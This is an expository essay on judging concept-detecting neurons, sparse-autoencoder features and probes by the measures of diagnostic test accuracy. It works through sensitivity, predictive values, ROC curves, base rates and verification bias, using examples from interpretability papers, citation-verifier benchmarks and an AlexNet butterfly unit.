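# Judging Concept-Detecting Units in Neural Networks by the Standards of Diagnostic Test Accuracy

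## Detection claims and the measures of a diagnostic test

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through layers of arithmetic, and researchers can read every intermediate number. Some of these numbers rise and fall with something a person can name. For example, one might be high when the text is in French and near zero otherwise. Researchers then say that it "detects" French. They may rely on such detectors to explain why a model gave a certain answer, for instance, or to raise an alarm when a model starts to write something dangerous.

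A claim like this has the same form as a claim about a medical test. The number corresponds to the test result and the concept to the disease, and the researcher infers the presence of the concept from the number. Diagnostic accuracy research, a branch of medicine, studies how often such inferences are right. The field has developed measures of accuracy and documented many mistakes, and much of this work also applies to neural networks.

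### Neurons, features and probes

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a *unit* as any single number that a network computes from its input. The simplest example is a neuron, one of the network's own components. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron in an image model that is active on pictures of dogs and cats but not of other animals. One would naturally call it a pets neuron.

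According to one popular hypothesis, networks store more concepts than they have neurons, as overlapping directions in the space of activations, so single neurons are often the wrong place to look for a concept. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to separate the directions. Its encoder computes many feature values, each of the form f(x) = max(0, w · x + b), where x is the list of the model's activations at one token (a word or piece of a word) and the weights w and offset b belong to that feature. Its decoder approximates x as a weighted sum of the active features. Training penalises reconstruction error and total feature activity, so most features are exactly zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a production language model from Anthropic. The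 largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. One of its features responds to references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a labelled property. To build a French detector, a researcher labels passages as French or not French, then fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for French passages. The labels define the concept before the probe is trained, whereas a researcher studying a neuron or an SAE feature starts with the unit and then looks for a name for it.

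A unit's name usually comes from the inputs that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the 20 texts that activate each feature most strongly, then try to establish two further claims. The first is that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active. To check this, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activating examples per feature from 0 (the feature is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it cleanly identifies the text). The second is that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a matching way. This is a causal claim, which has no equivalent in diagnostic testing. Only the first claim is a *detection claim*, a claim that a unit's activation shows whether a named concept is present in the input or in the model's behaviour.

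### Why medicine built a discipline around this

Medicine learned from chest X-rays that checking a test against the truth needs a discipline of its own. In the 1940s American researchers X-rayed some 1,200 people with four kinds of film to find out which was best for detecting tuberculosis. Five experts read the films. On the same 1,256 films of the standard kind, one expert called 56 positive and another called 100, and one expert's first reading missed 22% of the films he called positive on his second. Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, analysed these readings using sensitivity and specificity, and described a "vicious circle" beneath both measures, because finding out who is ill already requires a test. Signal detection theory was applied in the early 1950s to grading radar operators, whose record depends both on how well they can tell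 an aircraft from noise and on how readily they report one. Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, traces how the radiologist Lee Lusted brought the resulting methods into medicine in the 1960s. Later work examined the studies of tests. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, point out that a study's accuracy figures may not hold in the clinic if it uses only healthy people as controls or drops some patients from the analysis. They wrote their reporting checklist because published studies often left such facts out.

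### The two-by-two table

As an example with invented counts, suppose somebody has named an SAE feature "legal text", and its strongest examples are contracts, statutes and court judgments. The model processes 1,000 passages, and a person marks each one as legal or not. The feature counts as firing on a passage if its activation is above zero on any token.

| | Legal text | Not legal text | Total |
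|---|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | 80 (true positives, TP) | 90 (false positives, FP) | 170 |
| **Feature does not fire** | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 810 (true negatives, TN) | 830 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The unit is the test, and the concept is the condition. In the two-by-two table, each column holds passages with the same true status (concept present or absent), and each row holds passages with the same test result. Sensitivity and specificity are proportions within the columns, and the predictive values are proportions within the rows.

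Suppose also that the feature fires strongly on 50 of the 80 legal passages and on 9 of the 90 others. If a researcher counted only strong activations as firing, every measure would change.

| Measure | Meaning for this feature | Formula | Any activation counts | Only strong activation counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall, hit rate) | Share of legal passages on which it fires | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 50% |
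| Specificity | Share of non-legal passages on which it stays silent | TN / (TN + FP) | 90% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-legal passages on which it fires | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 1% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV, precision) | Share of firings that fall on legal passages | TP / (TP + FP) | 47% | 85% |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of silences that fall on non-legal passages | TN / (TN + FN) | 98% | 95% |
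| Positive likelihood ratio | How much more probable firing is on a legal passage than on another | Sensitivity / false-positive rate | 8 | 50 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | How much more probable silence is on a legal passage than on another | (1 − sensitivity) / specificity | 0.22 | 0.51 |

These measures usually come in pairs, according to *Cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews*, and either one is of little use alone. For example, a feature that fires on every passage has a sensitivity of 100%. Accuracy, the share of all passages that the feature gets right, is even less useful when the concept is rare. The legal-text feature is right on 890 of the 1,000 passages, or 89%, while a feature that never fired would score 90%.

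Likelihood ratios are the least familiar measures in the table and probably the easiest to apply to other samples. Before we know whether the feature fired, the odds that a passage is legal are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Firing multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of 8, giving 8 to 9, which is equivalent to the PPV of 47%. The PPV would change if the sample had a different share of legal text, even if the feature behaved identically on each kind of passage.

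### The ROC curve and the area under it

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the researcher's choice of threshold, which *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* calls arbitrary. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this choice by plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. Each such pair is an *operating point*. The legal-text feature has one operating point at a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 50%, and another at 10% and 80%. Its curve runs from (0%, 0%), where nothing counts as firing, through these two points, to (100%, 100%), where everything does. A useless unit's curve is the straight diagonal between the same endpoints.

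The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0.5 for a useless unit and 1 for a perfect one. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists that this number is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. This holds however the two sets of scores are distributed. In their worked example, a single reader had rated the CT scans of 109 patients, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-point scale. Comparing every abnormal scan with every normal one gave 0.893, exactly the area under the curve when its points are joined by straight lines.

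The same count works for the legal-text feature if activations at the same level (strong, weak or zero) count as ties. Pairing each of the 100 legal passages with each of the 900 non-legal passages gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs.

- Each of the 50 legal passages with strong activation beats 891 non-legal passages and ties with 9, which gives 50 × 895.5 = 44,775.
- Each of the 30 with weak activation beats 810 and ties with 81, which gives 30 × 850.5 = 25,515.
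- Each of the 20 with zero activation ties with 810 and beats none, which gives 20 × 405 = 8,100.

The total is 78,390, and dividing by 90,000 gives an AUROC of 0.87. The last line of the sum applies only to units like SAE features, which are exactly zero most of the time. No threshold can separate two zeros, so 0.09 of the 0.87 comes from tied pairs, which get half credit, the same as random guessing would earn on average.

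### Matching the parts of the two kinds of study

An accuracy figure depends on the whole study design. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should fix the population, the target condition, the index test and the accuracy measure before they start, since changing any of these changes the quantity under study. Its running example is a hypothetical trial of CT scanning for lung cancer. The table compares the parts of such a trial with those of a study of the legal-text feature, using Bossuyt and colleagues' terms.

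| Part | CT scan for lung cancer | Legal-text feature |
|---|---|---|
| Index test: the test under evaluation | The scan, as a radiologist reads it | The feature's activation on a passage |
| Target condition: what the test should find | Lung carcinoma | The passage is legal text |
| Reference standard: the best available way to establish the condition | Pathology, for instance on a biopsy sample | The reference label, from human readers or another model |
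| Patients | People with suspected lung cancer | The passages in the probing dataset, the set of inputs on which researchers test the unit |
| Cut-off | The degree of suspicion at which the radiologist calls the scan positive | The activation above which the feature counts as firing |
| Intended use | Diagnosis of people already under suspicion | Explaining a model's output, say, or flagging legal advice in live traffic |

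The row for patients requires a choice about what to count as one case. Medicine rarely faces this choice because patients are natural to count, whereas a text has no natural size. Researchers can score a unit token by token or passage by passage in text, or pixel by pixel in images, and the figures will differ. A passage-level score also needs a rule for combining token activations into one value, such as taking the highest, and that rule is part of the index test.

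Fierenz and colleagues also want a rule for handling what they call interfering events, such as a patient coughing during the scan. A passage too long for the model to process in full is similar. Excluding the passage will give different results from counting it as one where the unit did not fire, so researchers should report which they did.

### Three meanings of "detects"

The claim that a feature detects legal text can mean that a passage is legal text whenever the feature is active. PPV measures how often that is true. The claim can also mean that the feature is active on all legal text, which sensitivity measures. If it means both, testing it requires both measures, on the same inputs and at the same threshold. A likelihood ratio above 1 or an AUROC above 0.5 supports only the weaker claim that the activation carries some information about the concept.

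Oikarinen and colleagues imagine testing the pets neuron on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It fires on the dogs and the cat. Under the label "animal", its PPV is 100% because everything it fires on is an animal, but its sensitivity is only 50%. Under the label "dog", its sensitivity is 100% and its PPV is 67%. A researcher therefore needs sensitivity to tell "pet" from a label that is too broad and PPV to tell it from one that is too narrow.

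Much of the evidence in interpretability concerns whether a unit's firing implies that the concept is present. The ratings by Claude 3 Opus are of this kind, since they cover only texts on which the feature was active. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes, objects to the feature's name, arguing that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Both accounts can be true because PPV can be high at a high activation threshold and low at a threshold of zero, and the feature's name doesn't specify a threshold.

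Examples of a feature firing cannot show whether it fires whenever its concept is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts with the same semantic properties as a feature's activating examples and checked whether the feature fired on them. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to fire, even though human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the originals. Average sensitivity also fell as the SAEs got wider. This test measures sensitivity to texts like those that already activate the feature, which may be a narrower class than the concept the feature is named for. A "legal text" feature whose activating examples are all contracts could pass and still not fire on case law.

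For the claim in both directions, two common summaries combine PPV and sensitivity. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is 0.59 for the legal-text feature when any activation counts. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of true positives divided by the number of passages that are legal, activate the feature, or both, which is 80/190, or 0.42. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by corrupting the concept labels, either deleting half of them at random or adding extra ones, and checking whether the score dropped as it should. F1 and IoU were among the five that passed. AUROC failed, and the legal-text counts suggest why. Deleting half of the 100 legal labels at random halves the PPV on average, from 47% to 24%, but barely lowers the AUROC, from 0.87 to 0.85, because the 50 mislabelled passages are a small share of the 950 now labelled non-legal.

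These papers use the same terms with different meanings. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activation, so their "recall" is PPV in the medical table and their "precision" is sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for the presence of the concept when the feature is active, which in medicine is also PPV. This last difference matters only when detection has exceptions. Without them, "firing implies legal text" and "no legal text implies no firing" are the same statement, so PPV and specificity are both 100%. The legal-text feature does have exceptions. Its specificity is 90% but its PPV is only 47%, because its 90 false positives are a tenth of the 900 non-legal passages but more than half of the 170 firings.

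## How base rates change what a firing unit means

The legal-text feature's PPV of 47% holds only for a sample in which one passage in ten is legal. Bayes' rule gives the PPV for any other proportion.

### From sensitivity to PPV

Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. A share s × p of all inputs contain the concept and make the unit fire. A share f × (1 − p) lack the concept and make it fire anyway. PPV is the true alarms as a share of all alarms:

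PPV = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Dividing the true alarms by the false alarms gives the same rule in odds form:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × s / f

The left side is the odds that a firing is correct. On the right, p / (1 − p) is the odds, before looking at the unit, that the concept is present, and s / f is the positive likelihood ratio.

Take a unit with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 95.

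| Base rate | True alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

As the concept gets rarer, true alarms fall in proportion, while false alarms level off at about 10,000 because nearly every input lacks the concept. A firing is equally strong evidence in every row. At a base rate of 0.01%, it raises the probability of the concept from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 106, a large increase that still leaves the concept very unlikely. To reach a PPV of 90% at that base rate, the unit would need a likelihood ratio of about 90,000. If its sensitivity stayed at 95%, it could fire on only about one in 95,000 inputs that lack the concept.

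One remedy is to raise the alarm only when several units fire together, but how much this helps depends on the rule for combining them. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a system that checks each person against 1,000 attributes, each of which an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching. An innocent person's probability of matching all of 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. The probability of matching at least 15 of the 1,000 is 0.0226%, so the system would flag about 226 people in a city of a million innocents. If the city also had 100 real targets and the system caught all of them, the PPV would be only 31%.

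Psychologists faced this problem in the 1950s, when they used patterns of test answers and cutting scores to classify patients. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that such a method is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They added that most published methods were hard or impossible to evaluate, partly because studies almost never gave the base rates. *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* cites their observation that colleagues tended to treat the sensitivity of a sign as if it were its predictive accuracy. Reading "this probe fires on 95% of deceptive answers" as "an answer that sets off this probe is 95% likely to be deceptive" is the same mistake.

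Meehl and Rosen's standard requires a unit to beat the best guess from the base rate alone. If a concept is present in fewer than half of inputs, that guess is always "absent". A unit beats it only if its true alarms outnumber its false ones, which means a PPV above 50%. The legal-text feature narrowly fails, and so does the example unit at a base rate of 1%. But counting correct decisions treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss would be a disaster, it may well be worth having people check a hundred alarms to find one real case.

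### What a balanced probing dataset hides

Researchers often build probing datasets with equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept, because they need examples of the concept to measure sensitivity. If a concept occurs in one passage in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 passages will probably contain no examples of it.

A balanced dataset has a base rate of 50% by design. The odds before the test are then 1 to 1, so the formula reduces to PPV = s / (s + f), and even a mediocre unit looks precise. Balancing also makes large differences between units look small. A unit with a PPV of 99% on balanced data has a likelihood ratio of 99, while one with a PPV of 99.9% has a likelihood ratio of 999. At a base rate of 0.01%, their PPVs would be about 1% and 9%.

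A unit that produces no false positives in testing may still have a low PPV when the concept is rare. Suppose a unit with 95% sensitivity never fires on the 500 test inputs that lack the concept. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate is still 0.6%. If that were the true rate, the PPV at a base rate of 0.01% would be under 2%. Showing that a unit is usable on rare concepts takes far more inputs without the concept than with it.

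Medicine has a milder version of the problem. *Accuracy and predictive values in clinical decision-making* (1995) warns that most diseases are less common in clinical practice than in study populations, so published predictive values may differ substantially from those a doctor will see. It proposes standardising the published values for prevalence. To do the same for a unit, a researcher has to specify what population of inputs the unit is for and what counts as one input. If every passage is 500 tokens long and 1% of passages mention a certain drug, in one token each, the base rate is 1% per passage but 0.002% per token.

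### Citation verifiers at a realistic base rate

Language models sometimes make up references, and some conferences now use automatic verifiers to screen submissions for invented references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such verifiers on bibliography entries that were either genuine or faulty in one of 14 ways, such as citing an invented paper or listing the wrong authors for a real one. Most of the verifiers are language models given only the entry and a prompt. Bayes' rule applies to these verifiers as it does to units, even though they are whole systems.

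On the main public part of the benchmark, 54% of the entries are faulty, but Kim and colleagues consider 2% realistic for an actual conference. The table shows four of the verifiers. The F1 scores at 2% come from applying Bayes' rule to the measured sensitivities and false-positive rates.

| Verifier | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | PPV at 54% | PPV at 2% | F1 at 54% | F1 at 2% |
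|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 9.5 | 92% | 16% | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 5.7 | 87% | 10% | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 2.0 | 71% | 4% | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 1.3 | 61% | 3% | 0.73 | 0.05 |

On the benchmark, most flags from each of the four verifiers are correct. When only 2% of references are faulty, even the best verifier is wrong in five flags out of six. For a conference with 10,000 references, 200 of them faulty, Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 95 and wrongly flag 490 genuine ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch 183 and wrongly flag nearly 1,600. The choice between them depends on how many flags the organisers can check. Someone has to check them, because each flag is an accusation against a named author. Kim and colleagues also tried small open-weight models that detected nearly every faulty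 reference, but these models flagged more than 95% of all entries, so at a realistic base rate their flags would provide almost no information.

### Oikarinen and colleagues' tests of the measures

Oikarinen and colleagues come close to recommending measures that change with the base rate, as PPV does, over measures that do not. They expressed 19 published methods for evaluating a unit's name in a common form: a list of the unit's activations over a probing dataset, a list of labels for the named concept, and a formula that compares the two. They then asked which of 18 such formulas can distinguish a right name from a wrong one.

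A unit's name can be too narrow, as "dog" was for the pets neuron of Oikarinen and colleagues, or too broad, as "animal" was. Their two tests reproduce these errors on any dataset by corrupting the labels. The missing-labels test deletes half of the positive labels to imitate a name that is too narrow, and the extra-labels test doubles their number with random ones to imitate a name that is too broad. To pass, a measure had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the units in every test. They ran the tests on real units in vision and language models, including hidden neurons and probes, and on simulated units that match their concept perfectly, at base rates from about 50% down to 0.01%.

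Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation as the truth, which reverses other terms besides "recall" and "precision". They call the AUROC of a unit used as a detector "inverse AUC", and the average of its sensitivity and specificity, usually called balanced accuracy, "inverse balanced accuracy". The table below uses the medical meanings and shows how far each measure falls for a perfect unit.

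| Measure | Labels halved, base rate 10% | Labels halved, base rate 0.1% | Labels doubled, base rate 10% | Labels doubled, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| AUROC, balanced accuracy | 0.03 | 0.0003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
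| Correlation | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Besides F1 and IoU, the measures that passed were Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the curve of PPV against sensitivity). The version of AUPRC that passed again treats the activation as the truth. The usual version treats the activation as the score and fails only when about half of all inputs contain the concept. Doubling the number of positive labels then marks nearly every input as positive, so PPV is close to 100% at any threshold.

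AUROC and balanced accuracy fail for the reason shown by the legal-text counts, and the rarer the concept, the less they change when labels are deleted. If 1,000 of a million inputs contain the concept and the unit fires on exactly those, deleting half the labels lowers both measures only from 1 to 0.99975, while PPV falls from 100% to 50%. AUROC fell noticeably for 53% of the real units, and F1 for 94%.

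Real units can fail this way because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. If a neuron fires equally often on two rare concepts, its AUROC for detecting either one would be nearly 1, even though half its firings are responses to the other.

Random labels are a crude stand-in for a badly chosen name, so Oikarinen and colleagues also replaced image classes with broader and narrower categories from the lexical database WordNet. The same measures did well. In another experiment, they used units whose correct names were known, mostly neurons in a model's final layer, to test how reliably each measure scored the correct name above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0, correlation averaged 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, AUROC 0.76 and PPV alone 0.67. Cosine similarity did nearly as well as correlation, but it performed badly when a constant was added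 to every activation, even though this shift makes no functional difference to the network, so correlation is the safer choice. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that final-layer neurons may not be typical, and they regard passing the label tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

### Mixing the strongest activations with random inputs

Labeling a whole dataset is expensive, so researchers often score a unit on a small sample, with half the inputs chosen because they activate the unit strongly and half drawn at random. Oikarinen and colleagues list *Scaling Monosemanticity* among the studies that did this. They tested the practice with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample, but it failed the extra-labels test on this one because the score fell for only 60% of real units, compared with almost all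 under uniform sampling.

This again happens because the concept is rare. For a perfect unit with a base rate of 1%, all 25 of the strongest inputs contain the concept. The extra labels apply to about 1% of the remaining inputs, so 25 random inputs usually include none of them, and the overly broad name looks as good as the right one. Doubling the labels lowers the correlation by 0.15 on a uniform sample and by less than 0.003 on the mixed sample. The mixed sample effectively has a base rate of about 50%, whatever the true rate is, and it contains hardly any inputs on which the unit could have missed the concept.

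Weighting each input by the number of inputs it represents would remove this bias, and Oikarinen and colleagues accept oversampling if the inputs are weighted this way. The estimate would still be noisy, since all the evidence about missed cases would come from 25 random inputs.

### Two measures for two purposes

Diagnostic researchers like sensitivity and specificity because neither depends on the base rate. Oikarinen and colleagues reject AUROC and balanced accuracy, which are built from those two quantities, because they barely change when a rare concept is misnamed. The two positions are compatible because the fields use the measures for different purposes.

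A doctor who knows which disease a test is for can work out what a positive result means in a new group of patients by combining the sensitivity and false-positive rate reported in a study with the new group's base rate. This calculation is reliable only if the sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same in the new group as in the study, and often they are not.

An interpretability researcher naming a unit has one dataset and many candidate names, each with its own base rate. The measure must penalise a name both for firings it does not cover and for inputs it covers on which the unit does not fire. F1 and IoU do this because neither counts true negatives. AUROC gives credit for the huge number of inputs on which the unit does not fire and the name does not apply. However, its insensitivity to missing labels is sometimes an advantage. Researchers who test a unit on newly generated examples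 of a concept often compare them with a general dataset and assume that the concept is absent from it. Some of those inputs will contain the concept, but this hardly affects AUROC.

Problems start when people use a score for the other job. In terms of the quantities in Bayes' rule,

F1 = 2sp / (p + sp + f(1 − p))

For the unit with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, F1 is 0.97 at a base rate of 50%, 0.65 at 1% and 0.02 at 0.01%. An F1 score reported without its base rate therefore gives almost no information about how the unit will perform on other datasets. AUPRC has the same problem, because a unit that does no better than chance scores the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.3 is below chance on a balanced dataset but far above it for a concept found in one input in 10,000.

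Adding the base rate is still not enough to carry F1 over. Compare the example unit with a more cautious one.

| Unit | F1 at 50% | F1 at 1% | F1 at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 1% false-positive rate | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 50% sensitivity, 0.05% false-positive rate | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

At a base rate of 1%, the two units score the same. The sensitive unit looks much better on a balanced dataset, and the cautious one looks much better on rarer concepts. The four citation verifiers, whose figures are measured, show the same reversal. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest F1 on the benchmark but the highest at a base rate of 2%. Kim and colleagues therefore compare F1 scores only within one part of their benchmark, and use sensitivity and the false-positive rate to compare across parts. The verifiers' ranking by PPV, however, stays the same at every base rate, because changing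 the base rate multiplies each verifier's odds that a positive result is correct by the same factor.

A paper that gives PPV and sensitivity separately, along with the base rate of its dataset, leaves the reader able to work out the missing quantity:

f = sp(1 − PPV) / (PPV(1 − p))

The legal-text feature has a sensitivity of 80% and, at a base rate of 10%, a PPV of 47%. Its false-positive rate is therefore 10%. A reader can use the sensitivity and false-positive rate to calculate its PPV or F1 at any other base rate.

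## What the strongest activations leave out

Interpretability researchers are more likely to leave sensitivity unmeasured than any other quantity in Bayes' rule, because they usually name a unit from its strongest activations. If the 20 texts that activate a unit most strongly all mention watermelons, they name the unit "watermelon" without reading any passages about watermelons that failed to activate it.

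Automated naming has much the same gap. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A language model proposes a description of a feature after seeing its strongest examples, some examples from each lower range of activation, and some random texts on which it does not activate. The examples from lower ranges help expose false positives, but the random texts do little to expose missed cases of a rare concept, a weakness they share with Oikarinen and colleagues' mixed samples.

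### Verification bias

Doctors often have this gap in their data too. In prostate cancer screening, they usually recommend a biopsy only if a man's level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, is above a cut-off. Nobody then learns how many men below the cut-off have cancer. The resulting error is called *verification bias*. Begg and Greenes (1983, *Biometrics*) warned that leaving out unverified patients can seriously bias estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and that any adjustment needs an assumption about how patients were selected for verification. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and another that found it had gone unrecognised in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980.

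*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some of them then have a biopsy.

| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all people with this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

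Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the biopsied group contains too few of the missed cancers. Scaling the biopsy results up to everyone with an abnormal or normal scan gives 67 of 117 cancers caught, a sensitivity of 57%, and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

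This is Begg and Greenes' correction. In terms of a unit, let N₁ be the number of inputs on which it fires and N₀ the number on which it is silent. Let a be the share of labelled firings that contain the concept, and b the share of labelled silences that do. Then

sensitivity = N₁a / (N₁a + N₀b)

The correction works because a is the PPV, and *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values stay unbiased when the test result alone determines who gets verified. Doctors often break this condition by also ordering biopsies because of worrying symptoms. An interpretability researcher can meet it exactly by randomly choosing which inputs to label from those where the unit is silent.

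Labelling only the top activations gives no estimate of b. The unit fired on every labelled example of the concept, so the uncorrected sensitivity is automatically 100%, and the true value could be almost anything. Assuming that the concept is absent wherever the unit does not fire gives the same 100%. This assumption is an extreme form of what *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls differential verification, in which positive and negative results are checked by different methods. Using the better method only for the positives inflates both sensitivity and specificity.

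### How many silences to label

Labelling a random sample of the inputs on which the unit is silent fixes the bias but can leave a very uncertain estimate. In Cronin and Vickers' example, biopsies of 40 people with normal scans found five cancers. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if they had found two, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had their disease status verified, for a test with a true AUROC of 0.75. The middle 95% of the corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86.

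The legal-text feature does not activate on 830 passages, 20 of which are legal. If a researcher labels 100 of the 830 at random, the sample will contain two or three legal passages on average. The feature's true sensitivity is 80%, but the estimate would be 91% if the sample contained one legal passage and 66% if it contained five. About 7% of such samples would contain none, which would put the estimate at 100%. An estimate of sensitivity should therefore come with the number of missed cases found in the sample, or a confidence interval.

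### A Monarch butterfly detector in AlexNet

Some image datasets have a label for every image, so researchers can count the missed cases directly. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) did this for AlexNet, an early network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They recorded the activations of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers for the 721,536 images it classified correctly, and compared several measures of how selective a unit is for one class.

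| Measure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 60 most activating images that belong to one class | Above 0.9 for 14 units in layer fc7 |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | Mean activation on the class minus mean activation on all other images, divided by their sum | Above 0.9 for 1,487 units in layer fc7 |
| Recall at perfect precision | Share of the class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class | 0.08 for the best unit |
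| Maximum informedness | Highest value of sensitivity + specificity − 1 at any threshold, for any class | 0.91 for the best unit |

Precision and CCMAS make many units look like detectors, and neither penalises missed cases properly. Precision is the positive predictive value (PPV) at a very high threshold. CCMAS compares averages, so a unit that responds to only one image, which belongs to the class, gets a perfect score of 1.

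Of the 60 images that most activate the unit fc6.1199, 59 are Monarch butterflies. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2015) counts a unit as an object detector if its precision is above 0.75, so fc6.1199 would be a Monarch detector. The full table includes the images that this rule ignores.

| | Monarch | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Among the 60 strongest activations** | 59 | 1 | 60 |
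| **All other images** | 1,182 | 720,294 | 721,476 |
| **Total** | 1,241 | 720,295 | 721,536 |

The PPV is 98%, but the sensitivity is 59/1,241, or about 5%. The false-positive rate is one in 720,295, which gives a positive likelihood ratio of about 34,000. Firing at this threshold is therefore extremely strong evidence of a Monarch, but not firing barely lowers the probability of one. The likelihood ratio is rough because it depends on one false positive. With two among the top 60, it would be about 17,000.

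Without the labels, a researcher would have had trouble finding the 1,182 missed butterflies. They make up about one in 610 of the remaining images, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than two on average, and about a fifth of such samples would contain none. It would be more efficient to sample the images with weak activation separately from those with none, then weight each sample by the size of its group. Roughly 125,000 images activate the unit at least slightly, including all but 72 of the Monarchs. A sample of 1,000 from this group, leaving out the top 60, would contain about nine Monarchs.

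### Checking the 99% figure

Lowering the threshold detects more Monarchs but also produces more false alarms. This unit's informedness peaks at 0.82. Gale and colleagues report that at the threshold where it peaks, over 99% of the images above the threshold are not Monarchs, though their own counts imply a slightly lower share.

They define the false-alarm rate as the false-positive rate. With an informedness of 0.82, that rate cannot be more than 18%, so the 99% must instead be the share of alarms that are false. But that share can be at most 98.7%. Because 72 Monarchs have zero activation, sensitivity is at most 94.2%, and the false-positive rate is therefore at most 94.2 − 82 = 12.2%. At that rate there would be about 87,900 false alarms and 1,169 true ones. For another Monarch unit, with an informedness of 0.91, they again give a figure above 99%, but the maximum possible from the counts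 is about 98.1%. The manuscript accepted by *Vision Research* keeps the same definition and figures.

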